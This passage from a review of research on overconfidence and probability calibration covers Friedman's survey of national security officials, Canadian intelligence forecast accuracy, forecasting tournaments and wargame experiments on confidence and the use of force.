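| 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.235 |
| 57% | 32% | 0.231 |

In this example, telling likelier statements from less likely ones improves the score by 0.016, and overconfidence worsens it by 0.079, about five times as much. Friedman's advice, which matches the third row, is that officials should treat the chances of something they think is likely as closer to 60 percent than 90, and the chances of something they think is unlikely as closer to 40 percent than 10.

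Friedman calculates that 96 percent of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain of every answer. This figure is a better measure of how common overconfidence was than of how severe it was, since even a slightly overconfident person scores better by being a little less certain.

He also found that the more certain officials tended to be less accurate. They may still have known as much as their cautious colleagues. If two officials know the same amount and both are overconfident, the one who gives more extreme answers will have the worse score.

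### A tendency to believe the statement on the page

The officials' errors were larger when they gave high probabilities than when they gave low ones. When they said 90 percent they were 33 points too high, and when they said 10 percent they were 22 points too low. This may be because they had a false-positive bias, a tendency to believe false statements more readily than to reject true ones, or because the survey happened to contain too many plausible falsehoods.

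Friedman tested this by writing questions in two opposite versions and randomly choosing which one each official saw. Some officials estimated the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the others estimated the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. Because the split was random, the average answers to the two versions should add up to 100 percent. If answers to the ISIS version averaged 60 percent, for example, answers to the Boko Haram version should average 40 percent.

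Across 280 questions, the two averages added up to 110 percent. The total was above 100 percent for 244 of the questions, compared with about half expected by chance. So the officials leaned towards believing whatever they were asked about. Friedman suggests two possible reasons. People may find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, and they tend to agree with propositions they are given.

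The bias is fairly small, at about five points per statement (ten points split between two versions). It roughly explains why the errors were lopsided, but not most of the overconfidence. Shifting an even gap of 27 or 28 points by five or six gives 33 on one side and 22 on the other.

Friedman thinks that false-positive bias may underlie several problems that scholars usually study separately, including exaggerated threats and mutual optimism before wars. But a bias of ten points wouldn't usually be enough for mutual optimism to prevent a deal. In Fearon's $100 dispute, the two sides' estimates had to add up to more than 140 percent to make a deal impossible. With a total of 110 percent, they would fail to find a deal only if war cost them less than $10 combined. The survey also didn't ask officials about their own side's chances in a war, where wishful thinking might add to the bias.

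The direction of the bias depends on how someone frames the question. An adviser is likely to lean towards yes whether the question is "Will this strike work?" or "Will this strike fail?" Friedman therefore recommends that analysts estimate the chances of several possibilities together. In 2002 American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges, but the tubes were for ordinary rockets. Friedman thinks the analysts might have done better to divide 100 percent probability among centrifuges, rockets and other uses.

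### Words and forecasts

Officials rarely use percentages at work, so being asked for them might have distorted their answers. To check, Friedman had a random subset of participants in four of the survey's rounds answer with standard American intelligence terms, from "remote" to "almost certainly", which produced 13,480 answers. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time, though American guidelines now reserve that term for probabilities of 95 to 99 percent. Statements they gave a "remote chance" were true 12 percent of the time, so the officials were wrong far more often when they were nearly sure a statement was true than when they were nearly sure it was false.

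Friedman concludes that it makes little difference whether officials use words or numbers. He seems to be right at the top of the scale, where statements given a 95 percent chance were false 38 percent of the time, close to the figure for "almost certain". But words look much better at the bottom, where statements called "remote" were true 12 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for those given a 10 percent chance. Part of the reason may be that most people take "remote" to mean less than 10 percent.

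The officials were even more overconfident, and more prone to false positives, about the future than about the present. Friedman warns against reading much into the difference, because the questions about the future may have been harder. There were also only 2,546 forecasts. With about 100 people in an average session, they may cover just a few dozen events, and one surprising outcome would count against everyone who had been sure it wouldn't happen.

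### A two-minute briefing

Before some of the surveys, Friedman gave a random half of the participants a briefing, which they spent an average of two minutes reading. They learned that officials surveyed earlier had been overconfident, saw a graph of those officials' results, and read that almost all of them would have scored better with less certainty.

| | Briefed | Not briefed |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 689 | 643 |
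| Average distance of answers from 50 percent | 23 points | 28 points |
| Average Brier score | 0.274 | 0.291 |

Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the briefing caused the improvement. The briefing didn't teach the officials anything about world politics, and Friedman attributes 91 percent of the gain to their being less certain. The briefed group would still have done better by answering "50 percent" to every question. The briefing closed about two-fifths of the gap between the unbriefed group's score and the score that answer would have earned.

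It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Each official took only one survey, immediately after reading the briefing, and Friedman acknowledges that the briefing may have made people more cautious for a while without giving them a lasting skill. A briefing that makes everyone less certain would also worsen the judgements of people who were already too cautious.

In an older experiment, reported in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) told half of 80 German students that people usually overestimate their knowledge and asked them to keep this in mind. These students were just as confident as those who got no warning. Friedman gave his participants more information, including a graph of how people like themselves had done. His experiment was also more than sixteen times as large, so it could detect a much smaller effect.

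### Officials and the public

If realists are right that high stakes make officials judge well, officials should be better calibrated than people who have no professional reason to care. Friedman compared the officials' results with those of 775 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. This group had taken the survey he gave to a National War College class in 2015. He also compared the officials' results with those of volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large public forecasting tournament.

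| Stated probability | True, officials | True, online public | True, Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The officials were about as overconfident as the online public. Dartmouth reports that Friedman has found similar bias in undergraduates, master's students and financial professionals. The comparison with the public is imperfect because the officials' figures cover every session and the public took only one version of the survey. It is still fairer than the comparison with the forecasting volunteers, who were much better calibrated but answered different questions, which may have been easier.

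These results are evidence against the idea that high stakes are enough to produce good calibration. The German experiment adds a little more. Gigerenzer and colleagues offered some students 20 marks or a bottle of champagne for the best performance in their group. In the categories where the offer raised confidence, it did so by an average of 3.6 points, but the students got no more answers right. The stakes were far lower than in a war, but people can want to do well without knowing how. Every class in Friedman's study told him that feedback on their probability judgements was new to them.

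### Were the questions too tricky?

Some psychologists think that researchers create much of the overconfidence they find by asking unfair questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of guessing which of two German cities is larger. Someone who doesn't know might look for a clue, such as whether either city has a team in the top football league. In the late 1980s, when one of two large West German cities had such a team and the other didn't, the city with the team was larger 91 percent of the time. A person who had learned this from experience would feel about 91 percent sure, and would be right about that often with randomly chosen cities.

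People who write quizzes tend to choose questions with surprising answers. They are more likely to ask whether New York or Rome is further north than to ask about Berlin and Rome, because almost everyone wrongly says Rome is south of New York. A quiz full of such questions makes sensible people look overconfident.

To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues gave the students 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study and 300 questions comparing randomly drawn cities.

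| | General-knowledge questions | Random city questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Correct answers | 52.9% | 71.7% |
| Overconfidence | 13.8 points | −0.9 points |

The students' overconfidence disappeared when the questions were chosen at random. On the hand-picked general-knowledge questions, their results were similar to those of Friedman's officials. They were right 58 percent of the time when they were 81 to 90 percent sure and 72 percent of the time when they were certain. So a quiz with hand-picked questions can produce roughly the same results as the officials' in people with no particular bias.

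The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky replied that the city questions were easier, so the hard-easy effect could explain the difference. In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) collected results from 95 sets of hand-picked questions and 35 random ones. Average confidence was 73 percent on both kinds, but people were overconfident by 9 points on the hand-picked sets and 1 point on the random sets. Among hard sets of equal difficulty, overconfidence was 10 points on the hand-picked sets and 5 on the random ones.

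This suggests that selection matters even after allowing for difficulty, but some overconfidence remains on hard random questions. Juslin and colleagues think much of it comes from random errors in how people use the scale. Someone who means to say 95 percent can err a long way down but can err up only to 100, and such errors flatten the calibration curve even if the underlying beliefs are sound. Others disagree, including Harvey (1997), who concluded from a review of the debate that some overconfidence remains even when researchers choose representative questions.

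Friedman's questions weren't a random sample, because he had no list of all national security questions to draw from. The colleges checked that the questions were relevant, and he updated them over the years. The survey used somewhat more than 250 questions, so each got about 250 answers on average. That many answers are enough to measure precisely how officials handle those questions, but they can't show that the questions were typical.

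Tricky questions could account for a good part of the officials' overconfidence, though probably not all of it. The officials who didn't get the briefing were 78 percent sure on average. If they had been exactly that sure of every answer, their Brier score of 0.291 would mean they were right about 57 percent of the time, which is overconfidence of about 21 points. For questions of that difficulty, the trend that Juslin and colleagues found would predict about 15 points if the questions were hand-picked and about 8 if they were chosen at random. This estimate is crude, partly because most of the students in those studies chose between two answers, while the officials judged single statements.

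The paired questions don't help much with this problem. They show that false-positive bias is real, because reversing a question removes any effect of its wording. But reversing a misleading question doesn't stop it from misleading people. If most people wrongly believe that one armed group has killed more civilians than another, they will get the question wrong whichever way Friedman asks it.

Forecasts are a better response to the criticism that questions were chosen for their surprising answers, because the answers don't exist yet when the questions are written. The officials were overconfident in their forecasts too. Question writers could still favour dramatic events that seldom happen, and the small number of events limits how much the forecasts can show.

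The consistency of the results helps less. All nineteen groups were overconfident, as were men and women, soldiers and civilians, and Americans and non-Americans. Almost any subset of the questions gives a similar result, so a handful of bad questions can't have caused the whole effect. A general preference for surprising facts is still a possible cause, because it would affect every topic.

The results also limit how misleading the questions can have been. *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) reports 16 experiments in which people were more confident when they were right on questions most people got right, but more confident when they were wrong on questions most people got wrong. If the survey had consisted mainly of misleading questions, the statements officials thought likely should have been true less often than those they thought unlikely, but they were true much more often.

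Researchers could settle the matter by drawing questions at random from a defined list, for example by asking which of two randomly chosen countries has the larger army. Officials might do much better on such a test, but it might not resemble their work. Junior staff can handle the easy questions and pass the hard ones up, and an enemy trying to hide its plans will create misleading clues. A survey that overrepresents hard or deceptive questions may therefore be a poor guide to what officials know in general but a better guide to how they would do in a crisis.

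The criticism weakens some of Friedman's findings less than others. The officials and the online public faced the same kind of questions, so tricky questions can't easily explain why the officials did no better. The briefing also helped on these questions, but its benefit would shrink or reverse on questions where officials weren't overconfident.

Scholars do not seem to have published a reply to the study yet. A commentary in The Japan Times (2025) called it "exhaustive and alarming" and accepted its conclusions. Friedman has published his data and materials, so other researchers can check which questions produced the most overconfidence.

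### Quick answers and considered ones

The exercise, including the feedback, took about twenty minutes, so the officials can't have spent a minute on most statements. They had no documents, no colleagues to argue with and nothing at stake. A government considering a real strike can have analysts work on a question for weeks. Friedman says that his results measure intuition and that intuition is only one part of a national security decision.

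Intuitive judgement may play a larger part in the thinking of senior people than in that of their staff. Intelligence analysts often use formal methods to compare explanations, but Friedman notes that it would be very unusual for a president's top advisers to do so. The advisers' debates may also be less disciplined than their analysts' work, even when they have plenty of time.

Discussion may correct an overconfident first impression if colleagues hold different views, or strengthen it if they already agree. Mandel and Barnes found that analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit were underconfident in their written forecasts. Friedman suggests that the analysts' organisation may have overcorrected for the overconfidence that most officials start with.

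## The record of real intelligence forecasts and forecasting tournaments

The Canadian analysts who erred towards caution worked in the Middle East and Africa Division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes assessments for senior people across the government. Mandel and Barnes scored forecasts that 15 of them made between March 2005 and December 2011. In one, an analyst gave a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch a war within six months. The analysts' record is the best evidence that national security professionals can judge uncertainty well.

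### A unit that kept score

Few intelligence organisations check how their forecasts turn out. National Intelligence Estimates are the joint assessments of the US intelligence agencies. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, Abbot Smith recalled that whenever he spoke about them, someone asked how often they had been right, and his answer was "usually vague and unconvincing".

The Canadian division's forecasts could be scored because its analysts gave each one a numerical probability, choosing from nine values between 0/10 and 10/10. The finished reports left the numbers out, but Mandel writes in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, that the numbers still helped analysts remember what their words were supposed to mean. Managers reviewed the forecasts, and analysts usually consulted other experts and officials while drafting. Two experts from outside the division later decided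 whether each forecast event had happened.

Mandel and Barnes analyzed 1,514 forecasts with clear outcomes. In 94 percent of them, the analysts gave more than a 50 percent chance to an event that happened, or 50 percent or less to one that didn't. Their Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for forecasting the base rate every time. Starting from 0.240, the analysts' discrimination lowered the score by 0.182, and poor calibration raised it by only 0.016. Very few of their forecasts fell between 40 and 60 percent, so the score didn't come from staying close to even odds.

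Most of the calibration error was underconfidence, which averaged about 8 points. Median underconfidence was 11 points on harder forecasts and 4 on easier ones, the reverse of the hard-easy effect. It was 7 points on forecasts that mattered more to policy makers and 4 on the rest. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts follow a norm of caution, which becomes stricter when a question is difficult or important. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but no less underconfident.

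The division's average forecast was within one percentage point of the share of events that happened, so the division did not show the false-positive bias found among the officials in Friedman's survey.

### Correcting for too much caution

If a group of forecasters is reliably too cautious, someone can correct their numbers afterwards. Mandel and Barnes used this formula, in which *f* is the analyst's probability and *t* is the corrected one:

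*t* = *f*ᵃ / (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ)

The formula is easier to follow in odds. A probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1, and the formula raises those odds to the power *a*. An *a* of 1 leaves probabilities unchanged, higher values move them away from 50 percent, and lower values move them towards it. Mandel and Barnes tried values from 1 to 3 and found that 2.2 fitted best. With that value, odds of 3 to 1 become about 11.2 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.92.

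Since the division's scale had only nine values, they also rounded each result to the nearest one.

| Analyst's probability | After the formula | Rounded to the division's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 25% | 8% | 10% |
| 40% | 29% | 25% |
| 60% | 71% | 75% |
| 75% | 92% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% | 100% |

The formula cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 points to 4.2, and the rounded version cut it to 4.6. The gain would probably be smaller on new forecasts, because Mandel and Barnes chose 2.2 to fit the same forecasts they used to measure the improvement.

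Rounding is riskier than those averages suggest, because it turns a 10 percent chance into no chance. That matters little when the event is a cabinet reshuffle, but a leader who hears that a strike has no chance of starting a regional war may make a very different decision from one who hears the analyst's actual estimate of 10 percent.

Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts. The officials in the survey would need the opposite correction, with an *a* of about a quarter, which would turn 90 percent into 63 percent and 10 percent into 37 percent.

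### The forecasts nobody could score

The 1,514 forecasts were about two-thirds of the unconditional forecasts in the division's reports. Analysts had put no number on 16 percent of those unconditional forecasts because they had used words such as "could" or "might". Of the forecasts with numbers, about 20 percent had ambiguous outcomes.

Mandel and Barnes checked whether these gaps made the analysts look more accurate than they were. The Brier score rose to 0.090 when they gave the ambiguous cases partial scores, and to 0.097 when they treated "could" and "might" as 50 percent, but both scores are still very good. Even if all 381 ambiguous cases had been 90 percent forecasts that failed, the score would have been about 0.22, which is still better than the score for forecasting 50 percent every time.

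The finding of underconfidence is more fragile, and their checks covered only the Brier score. The analysts were right 94 percent of the time and, on average, about 86 percent sure. A rough calculation, which assumes they were just as sure of the ambiguous forecasts, suggests that the underconfidence would disappear if only 56 percent of those forecasts should have counted as right. If fewer should have, the analysts would have been overconfident.

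Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, extended the work to 3,622 forecasts. They translated verbal terms into numbers for 2,013 of them and again found very good calibration and discrimination, with some underconfidence. The other 1,609, or 44 percent, were too vague to score. Even with all of these counted as 50 percent forecasts, the analysts did much better than guessing, but so much imprecision is a poor sign for the readers of intelligence reports. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this research and found high accuracy and underconfidence whether or not the analysts had used numbers.

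All of this evidence comes from one government, which was unusual in tracking how accurate its forecasts were. An organisation willing to do that may also be better than most at forecasting.

### Who would want the bomb

American analysts have a more mixed record. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) examines judgements in National Intelligence Estimates from 1957 to 1966 about whether other countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Close to 80 percent of the 199 testable judgements were correct, but accuracy was only 39 percent in 1957 and 56 percent in 1958, compared with 92 percent in 1960. Miller's *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* gives the raw figures on calibration.

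| Probability the estimates gave | How often true, 1957–58 | How often true, 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 35% (of 17) | 76% (of 33) |
| 95% | 80% (of 5) | 82% (of 11) |
| 100% | 43% (of 14) | 94% (of 31) |

These figures imply a Brier score of about 0.12 for the later estimates and about 0.38 for the first two, which is worse than picking probabilities at random. The early analysts mostly erred by expecting too much proliferation. Only 44 percent of their predictions that a country would pursue nuclear weapons were right, compared with 64 percent of their predictions that one wouldn't.

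Miller concludes that the analysts learned from their early failures, and tests several other explanations.

- **Political attention.** President Kennedy made proliferation a higher priority, but he took office in 1961 and the estimates had improved by 1960.
- **New staff.** Eight of the thirteen people who sat on the supervising board in 1957 were still there in 1958, and the same number in 1960.
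- **Satellites.** The first American spy satellites arrived in 1959, but they weren't aimed at the nuclear programmes of the European allies and Japan, where the estimates improved.
- **Vaguer wording.** Analysts could have raised their score by committing themselves less often, but the share of judgements too vague to test was slightly higher in the 1950s.

The estimates normally looked ten years ahead, so analysts in 1960 couldn't yet have known how most of the 1957 forecasts would turn out. The improvement was largest for countries that the intelligence agencies had singled out as targets in 1958, where the Brier score fell from 0.520 to 0.065. Better information may therefore explain much of the improvement.

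The 199 judgements are also less independent than they look. Five countries account for 86 of them, and an analyst who understood Japan's position in 1960 could be right about it again in the next four estimates. The estimates improved most clearly on seven countries, six of them American allies and the other neutral Sweden. They got worse on Israel, whose weapons programme American intelligence had been slow to detect.

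Still, most of these long-range political forecasts were right from 1960 onward, although Kahneman and Klein consider such forecasting close to impossible. One possible reason is that nuclear policy usually changes slowly, so a good understanding of a country's position stays useful for years.

A researcher writing in Good Authority, a political science website, found that since the 1960s intelligence agencies have underestimated the technical progress of nuclear programmes ten times as often as they have overestimated it. The exaggerated estimate of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war was a major exception.

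### Reading numbers into reports

Most intelligence reports contain no numbers that a researcher could score. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) proposed asking several readers what probability a report implies. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) applied this method to 99 forecasts from 41 American reports. Five experienced analysts each read some of the reports and estimated the implied probabilities. Stastny and Lehner compared these estimates with prices on an internal prediction market, where intelligence staff trade points on whether events will happen. The market prices were 11 percentage points closer to the truth. According to Friedman's summary, the forecasts in the reports were overconfident on some subjects, underconfident on others and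 poorly calibrated overall.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, doubts that the study measured the reports at all. Before reading each report, the five analysts gave their own forecasts on the same questions. Mandel found that their readings of the reports correlated strongly with those forecasts (0.52, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Analysts whose own forecasts were less accurate also gave less accurate readings, with a correlation of 0.98, though from only five people.

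The scores support the criticism. The market's Brier score was 0.188, and the readers' own forecasts, made alone before they saw the reports, scored 0.194. The probabilities they inferred from the reports scored 0.252, about the same as saying "50 percent" every time. If the reports were really that bad, the experts assigned to each subject would have known much less than five outsiders. More likely, the readers struggled to extract a number from pages of prose, and the noise they added made the reports look worse.

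Stastny and Lehner also made some of their questions more specific than the reports. In an example they invented, a warning of a greater risk of widespread violence becomes a question about whether a clash will kill at least 100 people within a week. The added detail probably isn't the main reason for the poor scores, because scores were about as bad on the 28 questions that kept the reports' looser wording. The study is better evidence of how hard it is to extract a clear forecast from an intelligence report than of how good the forecasts are.

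### From Tetlock's experts to the Good Judgment Project

The best-known evidence that experts forecast politics badly comes from a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, published as *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that his experts were overconfident by 12 points on average. The figure was over 20 points for long-term forecasts in the experts' own fields, and only about 3 for short-term forecasts outside them. Specialists were no more accurate than people forecasting outside their speciality. However, Moore and colleagues note that the experts had no training in probability, no reward for accuracy and little timely feedback.

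Tetlock and his colleagues later set up the Good Judgment Project to test whether better conditions would produce better forecasts. It was one of five university teams in a tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began in 2011. After two years the project was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four. Its forecasters were volunteers, nearly all with a university degree, who received a small payment. They saw their Brier scores regularly and could update a forecast as often as they liked until the question closed. They also had to divide 100 percent among all the possible outcomes, which is close to the remedy Friedman recommends for false-positive bias.

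Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made over three years. On average, the forecasters were 65.4 percent sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and were right 63.3 percent of the time. They were therefore overconfident by about 2 percentage points (3 in the paper's abstract). IARPA had deliberately chosen uncertain questions, which normally makes overconfidence worse. People who called themselves experts on a question were no better calibrated than the rest.

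To compare the forecasters with the officials, Friedman used a less favourable figure from the same project. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reported that when the forecasters said "95 percent", they were 10 points too high.

Forecasters can be overconfident by 10 points at the top of the scale but by only 2 points on average. Suppose they say "95 percent" for a fifth of their forecasts and are right about 85 percent of those, while the rest are perfectly calibrated. Their overconfidence then averages 2 points. The project's forecasters similarly claimed complete certainty in 7.8 percent of their forecasts but were right about 84 percent of the time. These forecasts alone would account for more than half of the 2-point average. The worst of them came soon after a question opened, when forecasters had the least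 information.

The averages still leave a smaller disagreement, because Moore and colleagues found that forecasts made with 95 percent confidence came true 90 percent of the time. They had an extra year of data and left out the very best forecasters. They also counted someone who gave an event a 5 percent chance as 95 percent sure that it wouldn't happen. If the forecasters, like the officials in the survey, were more reliable when they thought something unlikely than when they thought it likely, combining the two would make high confidence look more justified. Nobody seems to have checked whether that explains the difference.

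For a government, errors in near-certain forecasts matter more than the average error, because leaders seldom order a strike when an adviser gives it a 65 percent chance and are more likely to act when someone is nearly certain. Even these forecasters, who were well calibrated overall, were overconfident when nearly certain.

Some people forecast much better than others. After the first year, the project put its 60 best performers, whom it called superforecasters, into separate teams. Their scores didn't slip back towards the average in the second year, as we would expect if they had only been lucky. On the scale used here, their forecasts in the first week of a question scored about 0.13, compared with 0.23 for untrained people working alone. In the last week, the figures were 0.04 and 0.13. Untrained forecasters in the last week of a question did about as well as superforecasters in the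 first, so a Brier score depends heavily on when people make their forecasts.

### Why the survey and the forecasting record can both be right

The officials in the survey were far too certain of their answers, while the Canadian analysts were a little too cautious. Researchers have proposed several reasons for the difference but have tested only some of them.

The difficulty of the questions explains part of the difference in overconfidence. A group that is right 94 percent of the time can't be overconfident by more than 6 points on average, because nobody can be more than 100 percent sure. The officials were right much less often, so they could be overconfident by much more.

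In their 2017 study, Mandel and Barnes tested whether the analysts had simply picked easy subjects. They reasoned that nearly certain forecasts should be the easy ones, but found that these separated events from non-events less well than the rest. The analysts' key judgements, the ones that a report highlights, were as good as their other forecasts. Both results, along with the greater underconfidence on harder questions, are evidence against easy subjects as the main explanation. But these tests compare the division's forecasts only with one another, so they can't show whether the subjects were as hard as the ones Friedman chose.

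Analysts also have some say in what they forecast and how they word it, while the officials had to respond to whatever they were given. An analyst who waits for clear evidence before making a forecast will score well but may warn too late. Intelligence analysts raised this objection with MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, arguing that an early warning can be more useful than an accurate one. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, considers whether an intelligence report was accurate, used sound methods and made a difference to a decision maker, and finds all three tests imperfect.

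The survey offers some evidence against another explanation, that analysts are individually better calibrated than generals and diplomats. Friedman found the same overconfidence at each of the four colleges, including Norway's Defence Intelligence School. If people headed for intelligence work are overconfident in a quick survey, the way an intelligence unit works may matter more than whom it hires.

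That makes review by managers and colleagues a plausible explanation, but researchers haven't tested it in an intelligence unit. Nobody has compared the Canadian analysts' first impressions with the forecasts their division issued. The closest evidence of what analysts can do without review comes from Stastny and Lehner's five readers. Their own forecasts, which no manager had checked, scored 0.194, much worse than the Canadian division's but much better than the officials' 0.280. With five people and different questions, this result only hints that review explains part of the gap.

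Accountability may also help explain the analysts' good calibration, though this is a conjecture. Mandel and Barnes point out that analysts have to defend their judgements to sceptical managers and policy makers, whereas Tetlock's experts knew that researchers would analyse their forecasts anonymously. In a laboratory experiment, people who expected to justify themselves were less overconfident in predicting other people's personalities. But the Good Judgment Project's volunteers were also well calibrated, and they had no boss, although they did know that someone would score their forecasts.

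Kahneman and Klein's theory suggests that feedback explains good calibration, but the record supports this less than one might expect. The Canadian analysts had no systematic feedback on their accuracy. The project's forecasters had plenty, but they were well calibrated from the start, and those with three years' experience were no better calibrated than newcomers. Moore and colleagues suspect that feedback mattered anyway, but admit that their data offer few clues about why the forecasters did so well.

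A fairly simple study could separate some of these causes. An intelligence unit could ask analysts for a quick private estimate when they start on a question, then record their estimates again after they have studied the evidence and after review. Scoring all three against the outcomes would show at which stage overconfidence falls, and whether review overcorrects and leaves the estimates underconfident.

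Until someone does this, a decision maker has reason to discount a confident first impression more heavily than a confident forecast from a unit with a good record. However, Mandel and Irwin found that even the Canadian forecasts became substantially less accurate when readers relied on their own interpretation of words such as "likely".

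## Experiments on stated probabilities, groups, wargames and training

Surveys and forecasting records show how often people are right when they feel sure, but they can't show whether overconfidence leads people to choose force, or what would reduce overconfidence. Experiments can help with both questions because researchers can randomly vary one thing, such as the wording of a briefing, and see how people's choices differ.

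### Confidence and the choice to attack

In *Dead Certain* (2012), Johnson, McDermott and colleagues revisit wargames they published in 2006, in which people on networked computers played leaders in a dispute. The men overestimated their chances of success but the women did not, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge the weakness that players may have attacked because they were trying to win a game.

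The 2012 study used more realistic crises. In it, 130 men, students and some staff at the University of California at Santa Barbara, said what they would do as American president about a hijacked airliner, a resurgence of the Taliban in Afghanistan, and a possible coup against a socialist leader in Latin America. In each crisis they could make a concession, negotiate or use force, and they chose force 34 percent of the time. They then rated, from 0 to 10, how likely their choice was to succeed.

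The more confident men tended to choose more aggressive policies, but the correlation was weak (0.19, where 1 is a perfect correlation). In a random pair of men who differed in both confidence and aggression, the more confident one would have been the more aggressive about six times in ten. Conservatism was more strongly correlated with aggression (0.31). The link with confidence almost disappeared when Democrats and Republicans were considered separately, though there were only 19 Republicans. It remained after a statistical adjustment for how liberal or conservative the men said they were.

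Neither study shows that confidence causes attacks, because the researchers didn't control how confident anyone was. Someone who chose force for other reasons could have convinced themselves that it would work. People also have good reason to want better odds before storming an aircraft than before opening talks, so even perfectly calibrated people might be more confident when they choose force. Johnson and colleagues reject that explanation, partly because Republicans tended to be more confident than Democrats who had chosen the same policy, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

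An experiment that randomly varied the stated odds provides stronger evidence on cause. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) showed 208 officials at the US National War College and 1,458 members of the online public three fictional proposals: a hostage rescue, a drone strike, and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. In the hostage rescue, the fictional analysts put the probability that the hostages were at the suspected site at 80, 65 or 50 percent. People generally supported proposals with good odds and opposed those with poor ones. If advisers overstate the odds of success, then, officials will probably support more operations than they should.

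### Groups, officials and the public

Leaders seldom decide alone, so their errors would matter less if their advisers corrected them. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) used three large experiments to test whether groups reduce three biases that make conflict more likely. Two of the biases came from Kahneman and Renshon's list: undervaluing an offer because a rival made it, and gambling to avoid a loss. The third was the intentionality bias, a tendency to assume that other people meant the harm they caused.

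The groups were about as biased as individuals. It made little difference whether a group had a leader or decided as equals, or how diverse its members were. In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, said the work challenges the idea of "groups as a panacea for improving decision-making".

None of these three biases is overconfidence, however, and some evidence suggests that teams improve probability estimates. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, analysed forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which randomly assigned some people to work in teams and some to take a short course. People who did both had an average Brier score of 0.136, compared with 0.189 for those who did neither (lower is better), though some of that difference comes from the course.

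These results are compatible, because a group can cancel out only the errors its members don't share. If five advisers' estimates are scattered around the true chance of success, their average will be close to it, but if all five are 20 points too high, the average will be too. A cabinet that wants to correct a shared bias needs information beyond its members' estimates, such as a base rate or its own past record.

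Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, and officials might behave differently. Kertzer examined this in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), which combines 162 comparisons from experiments on both political elites and ordinary citizens. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences in how the two groups make decisions. The 2017 experiments on officials fit this pattern. Officials estimated probabilities considerably better than the online public, but the two groups responded similarly to the changes the researchers made.

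This makes experiments on the public more useful as a guide to how officials decide. But it doesn't show how either group would behave with lives at stake, because the officials in such experiments also made hypothetical decisions.

### Do numbers make leaders reckless?

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, America's Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave a force of Cuban exiles about a 30 percent chance of toppling Fidel Castro. The chiefs told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean that the odds were good, according to a 2018 study by Friedman and colleagues.

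A number would have prevented that misunderstanding. But many people in intelligence worry that numbers make guesses look scientific, and that leaders will then be more willing to act on weak evidence. To test this, the 2017 study gave some people the odds in words and others the same odds as percentages. Participants then rated their support for each proposal on a seven-point scale.

| Participants | Proposals | Change in support when the odds were numbers |
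|---|---|---|
| 208 officials, National War College | All | −0.10 (could easily be chance) |
| The same 208 officials | Hostage rescue with middling odds | −0.92 |
| 199 officials, Air University | Hostage rescue with middling odds | −0.81 |
| 1,458 members of the online public | All | −0.45 |

These results show no sign that numbers make people reckless. It is less certain whether numbers make officials more cautious. That effect appeared in two separate groups of officials, but only for one version of one proposal. Air University officials who saw numbers were also more inclined to wait for more information, by about one point on the seven-point scale.

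Friedman and colleagues say it is unclear whether people who saw numbers weighed the risks more carefully or just disliked deciding on the basis of numbers. Their materials suggest another possibility. In the hostage scenario, it was "likely" (65 percent in the numerical version) that the hostages were at the site and "very likely" (80 percent) that soldiers could rescue them if they were. People who saw the numbers could multiply them and find that the mission had only about a 52 percent chance of success, which would be better reasoning and is hard to do with words.

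The other possibility is that the conversion from words to numbers was faulty. The study's conversion rule turned an "unlikely" chance that the raid would harm civilians into a chance of about 35 percent. Most people take "unlikely" to mean something closer to 16 percent, according to a review of earlier research that the study cites. People who saw numbers may therefore have opposed the raid because it looked more dangerous to civilians.

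### Putting a number on one's own judgement

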